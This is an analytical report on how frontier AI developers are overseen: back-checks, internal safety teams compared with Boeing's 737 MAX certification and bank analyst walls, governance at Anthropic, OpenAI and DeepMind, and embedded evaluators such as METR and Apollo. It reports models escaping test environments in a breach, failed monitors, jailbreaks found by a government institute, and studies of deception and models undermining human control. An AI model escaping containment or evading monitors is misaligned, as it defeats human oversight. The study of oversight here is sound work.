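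### Back-checks on AI evaluators

A government could start back-checks without deciding who should choose the evaluators. It would send a second team to repeat part of an assessment, without telling the first team in advance which part. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the same computing budget. Otherwise, a difference in methods could be mistaken for a false report. This would be difficult under the FRONTIER Act because each IVO proposes its own methods. The second team would have to follow the first team's plan.

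The sampling rate would also have to be higher than in Gujarat. If each visit there had an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsified the results of 20 visits would have had about a 99 per cent chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8^20). An AI evaluator might do only three major assessments in a year. At the same rate, it could slant all three and still have a 51 per cent chance of escaping any check (0.8^3). With so few assessments, a government could recheck part of every one.

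Back-checks would catch an invented score or a test that nobody ran, but not a badly chosen test, just as repeating the official laboratory test did not expose Volkswagen. They would also be less useful against bias in judging what the scores mean. The pollution auditors had a legal limit to compare their readings with, and their main fault was reporting false numbers. An AI evaluator could report every number correctly and still underestimate how much a model would help an attacker. To check that judgment, the second team would have to reach its own conclusion from the same evidence before seeing the first team's.

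The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary nearly all the power needed to try this. The Under Secretary could at any time order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill doesn't require these checks to be random, frequent, or done by a different IVO. If the Under Secretary merely told the developer to obtain another assessment, the developer might be able to choose the second checker as well as the first.

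## Can a separate safety team inside the company judge independently?

A developer's own safety staff see its work every day, while outside checkers usually see it for a few weeks at a time, so the staff could stop a mistake before any outsider heard of it. Internal separation means giving the safety decision to people in the company who do not answer to those who gain from release. Several developers have promised to form internal safety teams under the White House accord, but such teams can have a great deal of independence or hardly any.

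### What makes a team separate

Suppose a developer's head of safety testing thinks a model's results on biology tests are too close to the threshold and wants another month to investigate, but the head of products has planned the launch for Tuesday. Whether the safety head can keep insisting on the extra month depends more on how the company has structured her job than on her courage.

If the head of the safety team reports to the head of products, he can settle any disagreement between them himself. If she reports to the chief executive, someone more senior has to hear both sides, though the chief executive also wants the revenue. Direct access to the board lets her raise an objection without going through either of them, but this helps only if the directors have the time and knowledge to understand it.

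Whoever sets a safety team's budget decides how many tests it can run. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported the next year that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised amount. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. A manager who sets a safety evaluator's bonus can also reward her for being flexible.

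The safety team needs to see the raw results, logs and unreleased models without asking permission from the people whose work it is judging. It also needs to know whether it can veto a launch or only advise against it. If it can only advise, the launch goes ahead unless somebody senior takes its side, which is less likely when everyone is in a hurry.

A safety chief's veto offers little protection if the people she blocks can replace her. Paul Moore, who was in charge of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, said he warned its directors that the bank was growing too fast. The chief executive dismissed him in 2004. HBOS denied that his warnings were the reason and settled his legal claim. The bank needed a rescue in 2008.

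A well-protected safety team still works for the company, and its members often own shares in it. The advisers in the company-sale experiment favoured their client even when they earned a flat fee, so separating a safety team may reduce the pressure on it without making it neutral.

### Three lines

Large companies often divide responsibility for risk using the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the people whose work creates a risk. At an AI developer, these would be the researchers and product teams who train and release models. The second line sets the rules, advises the first and challenges its decisions, which is roughly what a safety team does. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board and checks whether the other two are doing what the company claims.

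Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, applied the three lines of defense model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that developers also need the third line, internal audit. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture than management does, and take reports from worried employees. He also noted that internal audit slows people down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors good enough to notice what is wrong.

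That last limitation is serious if the auditor has to judge how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but much less so if the auditor only has to check whether a safeguard is switched on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic missed a gap in its filters for eleven months. A competent auditor with a list of safeguards and access to the logs might have found either problem without AI expertise.

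Internal auditors can also look at models that the company uses but has not released. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that current external checks largely do not cover the risks from such models.

Banks provide some evidence on whether a strong second line helps. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's seniority and pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers may explain only part of the difference. Still, most of the banks that did badly also had risk departments, which suggests that a department's standing within the bank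 matters more than whether the bank has one.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a group of employees judging their own company's product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every American aircraft, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. A 2005 rule let the agency delegate to a whole organisation instead.

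Boeing adopted the new arrangement in 2009. It chose the members of its certification unit itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. More than 1,000 employees eventually held this authority, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. Many members also had ordinary engineering jobs at Boeing.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. Near the start it had handed over 28 of 87 certification plans, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had handed over 79 of 91. It approved the aircraft on March 8, 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

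### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed turns, but in 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down again and again.

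Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX, and regulators were more likely to demand training for a prominent new system.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, describes information that members of Boeing's certification unit had but did not pass on to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff proposed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system,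 and an employee with FAA authority agreed.

In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know how powerful the software had become.

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading had set off MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control.

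### Pressure inside the unit

In 2016, the year before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its certification unit. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee included these figures in its final report.

A larger unit may not have made it much more likely that somebody at Boeing would speak up. Suppose three members see the same problem and each has a 29 per cent chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all three keep quiet is only about 2 per cent (0.29^3). But colleagues who share a manager and a pay system are likely to fear the same thing at the same time, so the true figure could be close to 29 per cent, and adding a fourth colleague would then hardly lower it.

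An employee who took a concern to the FAA could not count on support there either. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its report, but the department's inspector general, who answers to neither party, reached compatible conclusions. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), he found that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. He also noted the FAA's excellent historical safety record, which the agency built while delegating a great deal of work to manufacturers. One disaster can't show that delegation usually fails. The survey has a similar limitation, because there is no matching figure for engineers who worked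 for the FAA itself.

Boeing's unit was only partly separate from the company. Its members had excellent access to the evidence and legal authority to withhold approval, but Boeing picked them, set their pay and managed their careers. The most damaging failures occurred when people in the unit didn't pass on information that would have alarmed the FAA.

### Did the pressure stop after the reform?

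Congress changed the system in December 2020. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA approves each new member of a certification unit and assigns its own advisers to the members. Managers who interfere with a member's work for the FAA face penalties, and manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems such as MCAS.

Two months later the inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. It was still "not clear" that the agency could spot serious new safety concerns at Boeing's unit, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The FAA interviewed 32 members of the unit in 2021, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to speaking openly. The sample was small and the questions differed from those in Boeing's survey,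 so the interviews can't show whether conditions had improved since 2016.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the unit, leaving fewer opportunities to interfere with its members or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

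That incident happened between September 2023 and February 2024, so at least some pressure continued after both crashes and the reform. The member had apparently reached the right conclusion, and the FAA found out, which is an improvement on what happened with MCAS.

### Stock analysts and their bankers

Separation has worked better at investment banks, where researchers can also measure the results. These banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares, and they employ analysts who advise investors whether to buy those shares. In the late 1990s, analysts' pay often depended partly on how much banking business they helped win. Some recommended shares that they ridiculed in private emails, which New York's attorney general published in 2002.

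Ten large banks agreed in April 2003 to pay about $1.4 billion to settle with regulators, and two more joined in 2004. The settlement barred bankers from influencing analysts' budgets, appraisals or pay, and from taking analysts along to win business. The banking and research departments had to have separate reporting lines and offices, and compliance staff had to supervise many of the conversations between them.

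Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006) found that the share of "buy" ratings fell from 74 per cent in mid-2000 to 42 per cent in June 2003. Separation can't explain most of that drop, because the market also crashed in that period, and new rules in 2002 required firms to publish how many of their ratings were favourable.

A better test compares analysts whose bank did business with a company to other analysts covering the same company. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that, after the reforms, the conflicted analysts were no longer more likely than the others to issue optimistic ratings, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations also became less informative overall, so investors gained less than the change in ratings might suggest.

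Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) separated the effect of the settlement from that of the industry-wide rules introduced at about the same time. The bias fell substantially at the banks that had signed the settlement but persisted at other large banks, which were subject only to the general rules. The banks that signed had also been caught and punished, and may have been more afraid of a second offence, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the departments.

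Those walls sometimes failed even there. In 2014 the industry's regulator fined ten firms, including several that had signed the 2003 settlement, a total of $43.5 million for using their analysts to compete for a role in a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us.

The settlement went further than Boeing's arrangement because it removed control of analysts' pay and budgets from the people who gained from favourable opinions. It was also backed by a court order. Anyone could read the analysts' ratings and compare them with how the shares later performed. AI developers could copy the rules on pay and budgets fairly easily, but outsiders would find it much harder to check the results, because a safety team's advice is usually secret and no team without a conflict of interest is judging the same model.

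### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer must approve relevant decisions, so in principle he can refuse. Anthropic does not specify in the policy who appoints him, who can dismiss him, or what happens if he and the chief executive disagree.

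Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, took over the post from another co-founder in 2024, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. A co-founder is harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary employee. But he also helps run the business and would gain a great deal from its success, so the appointment gave the officer influence but not much independence from the business.

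The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the risk report, the decision and any internal criticism only after the two executives have approved the report. The Trust is a body of outsiders that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its mission. Both bodies must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible because competitive pressure makes the argument tempting. But Anthropic's own experts draft the report and the two executives approve it, so people inside the company can influence how much the case appears to rely on that argument.

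The Trust's main power comes from a special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. It also chooses its own new members. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on KSL, reports that the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. It also reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

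Accounts differ on how much the Trust can stop. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can block company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing for the share sale, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The safety policy gives the Trust a few specific powers, such as approving reports that rely on marginal risk, requesting an outside review and approving the reviewer. For anything else, it would have to work through the directors it elects, which might take too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

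In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its recent appointments include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard astrophysicist. They may be hard to intimidate, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the evidence. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the agreement governing the Trust was not public in October, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might dissolve the Trust.

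There is no publicly known case of the officer, the board or the Trust refusing a release. Anthropic has held back or restricted some models, but it has not disclosed whether anyone had to overrule a colleague to do so.

### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, lets the company's leadership accept or reject the recommendation and gives a board committee oversight of the decision. Under the framework's first version, the chief executive appointed the group's members to one-year terms and could override them, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. An adviser who might need the chief executive's support to keep the role has a reason to avoid giving unwelcome advice.

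The board committee is more independent. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which is a for-profit company, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they obtained a promise that the committee could require safeguards and halt a release. They also required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

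The committee has used its power to delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed a release at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the clearest public evidence that an internal safety body can slow down a frontier developer, and it emerged only because of the lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, quotes it and notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened.

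The same group doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. As of September, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's, and OpenAI had until late October to add a second. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that are OpenAI customers. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from test environments before the Hugging Face breach. When engineers linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27, the staff handling it advised that stopping the test "was not required".

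OpenAI's safety staff have a less settled place in the company than the committee does. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from its researchers. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. The episode is good evidence that safety concerns can delay a launch, but weak evidence about who has the power to insist on a delay, because OpenAI did not say which person or committee had made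 the decision.

### Who decides at Google DeepMind

A forum called Launch Review approves Google DeepMind's models for release, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026). A separate council on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) includes Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Google added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

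Google has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how independent the forum is. It offers hardly any separation if its members also run the products waiting for approval, but it could be stronger than either rival's arrangement if safety specialists have a veto there.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Launch Review forum |
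| Who appoints the safety officer or advisers | Not specified in the policy | Chief executive, under the framework's first version | Little disclosed |
| Who can overrule a decision to release | Board; the Trust in limited cases | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Little disclosed |
| Refusals on public record | None known | Two formal delays, without details; GPT-6.1 Astra, decider not named | None known |

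### Protection for people who speak up

Members of the Boeing unit knew things that the FAA needed to hear, so a separate team also needs a safe way to report information without going through its own managers. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

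Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and a contractor might have even less protection.

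Illinois's protections begin in January 2027. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, but most staff at the leading American developers work in the United States. Anthropic's share sale may also have given its employees some protection, because American law protects people at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Such fraud could include a false statement to investors about safety.

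Company policies can go further than the law or undermine it. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from these terms. Anthropic promises in its current policy that no such agreement will stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Its employees can report violations of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to him, and complaints about the officer himself can go to a director. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report without redactions, so many people could spot and challenge a misleading public version.

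Protecting employees from punishment for raising concerns does not ensure that managers will act on those concerns. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and urged him to stop the production line. Boeing kept it running. Faulty assembly did not cause the MCAS failures, but Pierson had raised a serious concern with the right person and had no power to stop production himself.

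The law is also better suited to reports of broken rules than to disagreements over judgement. An employee who finds that her company skipped a required test can point to the rule it broke. If she only thinks that her colleagues should have called a risk moderate instead of low, she may have trouble showing a specific and substantial danger. Many disputes about AI models are over judgements like this one, and her objection may never become known outside the company unless someone inside has both the power to delay the release and a duty to record why.

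## How much can outside evaluators of AI developers verify today?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices with unreleased models, internal documents and training records. Few outsiders had seen such material before. How much the evaluators can verify depends on the task the developer gives them and what it lets them see and publish.

### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, verifying a fact

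Suppose a developer writes that filters block dangerous requests to its model at all times. An evaluator who tests the model sends it dangerous requests and records which ones get through. An evaluator who reviews the developer's argument asks whether the filters would make the risk acceptable if they work as described. To verify the statement itself, someone has to check the logs to see whether the filters were running all year.

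Anthropic's filters had a gap that the company overlooked for eleven months. A reviewer reading its written argument would probably have missed the gap too, and a tester would have found it only if they happened to send the right requests to the affected part of the system. Someone with access to the logs would have had the best chance of finding it.

Testing relies least on the developer's word, because evaluators see what the model does. But the developer decides which version they get and when. Until recently, that was often the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. The dates of METR's work on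 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, fit this argument. On June 26, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests, according to its *Updates* page. The next day, OpenAI received an alert about its models' escapes and failed to act on it.

METR has also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first, METR said, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents are probably the best evidence of the three, because staff wrote them without knowing an outsider would read them. But a reviewer who sees only what the company provides can find a flaw in its reasoning much more easily than a false figure.

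Verification is the rarest of these tasks because the evaluator needs to choose which records to look at. METR has come closest by testing the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found weaknesses at both companies.

### How much each assurance level takes on trust

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit could tell how much confidence it deserves.

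| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company tells them | The best of current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company tells them | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
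| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, closely enough to rule out any deception that matters | Nothing that could hide such a deception | Not yet feasible |

The top level is demanding because the company owns the computers, keeps the logs and employs the witnesses. To rule out deception, auditors would have to know that the model they tested is the one in use, that nobody edited the records, and that no other model is running somewhere they haven't looked. The proposal calls for research and early trials to make this possible.

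The lower levels are still useful because an auditor can find honest mistakes without ruling out fraud. Most of the errors described so far, such as the badly worded survey about Claude Opus 4.6, involved people who seem to have believed what they wrote.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the proposal, so some of today's evaluators helped design the scale that others may use to judge them.

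### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

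Six METR employees have desks in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic has two other evaluators: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. They get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Accenture also has a commercial partnership to bring Anthropic's models to business customers, which makes it an odd choice for a company that wants financially independent evaluators.

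Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests could be hard to provide because a second team cannot repeat a test on a model it has no permission to use.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with narrower terms.

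| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people inside for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
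| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | A place for its researchers alongside OpenAI's |

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo and METR at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He is glad that OpenAI set up the programme voluntarily and thinks it chose credible partners, but he does not think the programme keeps Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce likewise says it does not consider its own access comparable to an employee's.

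Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

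The public will see less of Transluce's findings than the directors will. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model. This restriction matters because an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found that another such model was deceptive, the directors would know but customers and neighbouring companies would not.

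Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right as essential. OpenAI cannot redact one of Apollo's findings simply because it is unfavourable, but it may redact the supporting evidence. These rights can't supply missing evidence, but they make it harder for a developer to present a narrow inspection as a thorough one.

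Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea.

### Who may talk to whom

Critics of OpenAI's programme are especially worried about evaluators' access to its staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

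Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that an employee can be mistaken or may know only part of what happened. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

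The choice of interviewees can matter more than their number. Suppose that 5 per cent of a company's staff know about a problem and would mention it if asked. An evaluator who interviews 15 staff at random has a 54 per cent chance of meeting at least one of them (1 − 0.95^15). If only 1 per cent do, the chance falls to 14 per cent. If the company chooses the interviewees, the chance could be close to zero, even if none of them says anything untrue.

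OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for evaluations of this kind and that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list. It also said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027, which may bring wider access, but the details are not final.

### Government testers

Government institutes have an advantage over private evaluators. Taxpayers fund them, so they can survive without a developer's goodwill. They may also be able to use classified knowledge about weapons. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American institute, then under another name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test new models before and after release.

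That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. When they published their results, they warned that their time and resources had been limited. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose protections it had tested. One took about ten minutes to find, while a similar one for a model released six months later took more than seven hours.

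Results like these are valuable because they don't depend on what the developer says about its protections. But they are mostly about models, not how the company behaves. An institute that breaks through a filter in ten hours learns about the filter, but not whether the company's managers ignored a warning. Because this testing began with voluntary agreements, the institutes have also needed developers' cooperation, as private evaluators do.

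### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what deep access can achieve. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, the company has less time to test each one, and people could eventually lose control of the process.

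METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

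METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are.

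METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration is even less certain. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and that guess is right, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

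### What the access revealed

METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research a good deal faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

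Anthropic's public statement described the acceleration as "less than two". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was true for that indicator, but a reader could not have told whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The measurements were too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. In this small case, Anthropic chose the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions, and no outsider could have spotted this without the private report.

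In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had also accepted the previous report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate.

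### What Anthropic removed, and what a reader can still check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers speed up their own work. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

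Some reasons for secrecy are good. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help competitors, including any that are less careful. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

METR and Anthropic's researchers both found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers lose more by relying on METR's summary when the evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might have read it differently and outsiders can't get that second opinion.

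Readers can check whether the scores of Anthropic's released models have risen faster since late 2025. They can also judge whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it could describe, and use its table to see what is missing. They have to take on trust the scores of unreleased models, the figures on computing power and staff, and almost everything behind the estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration.

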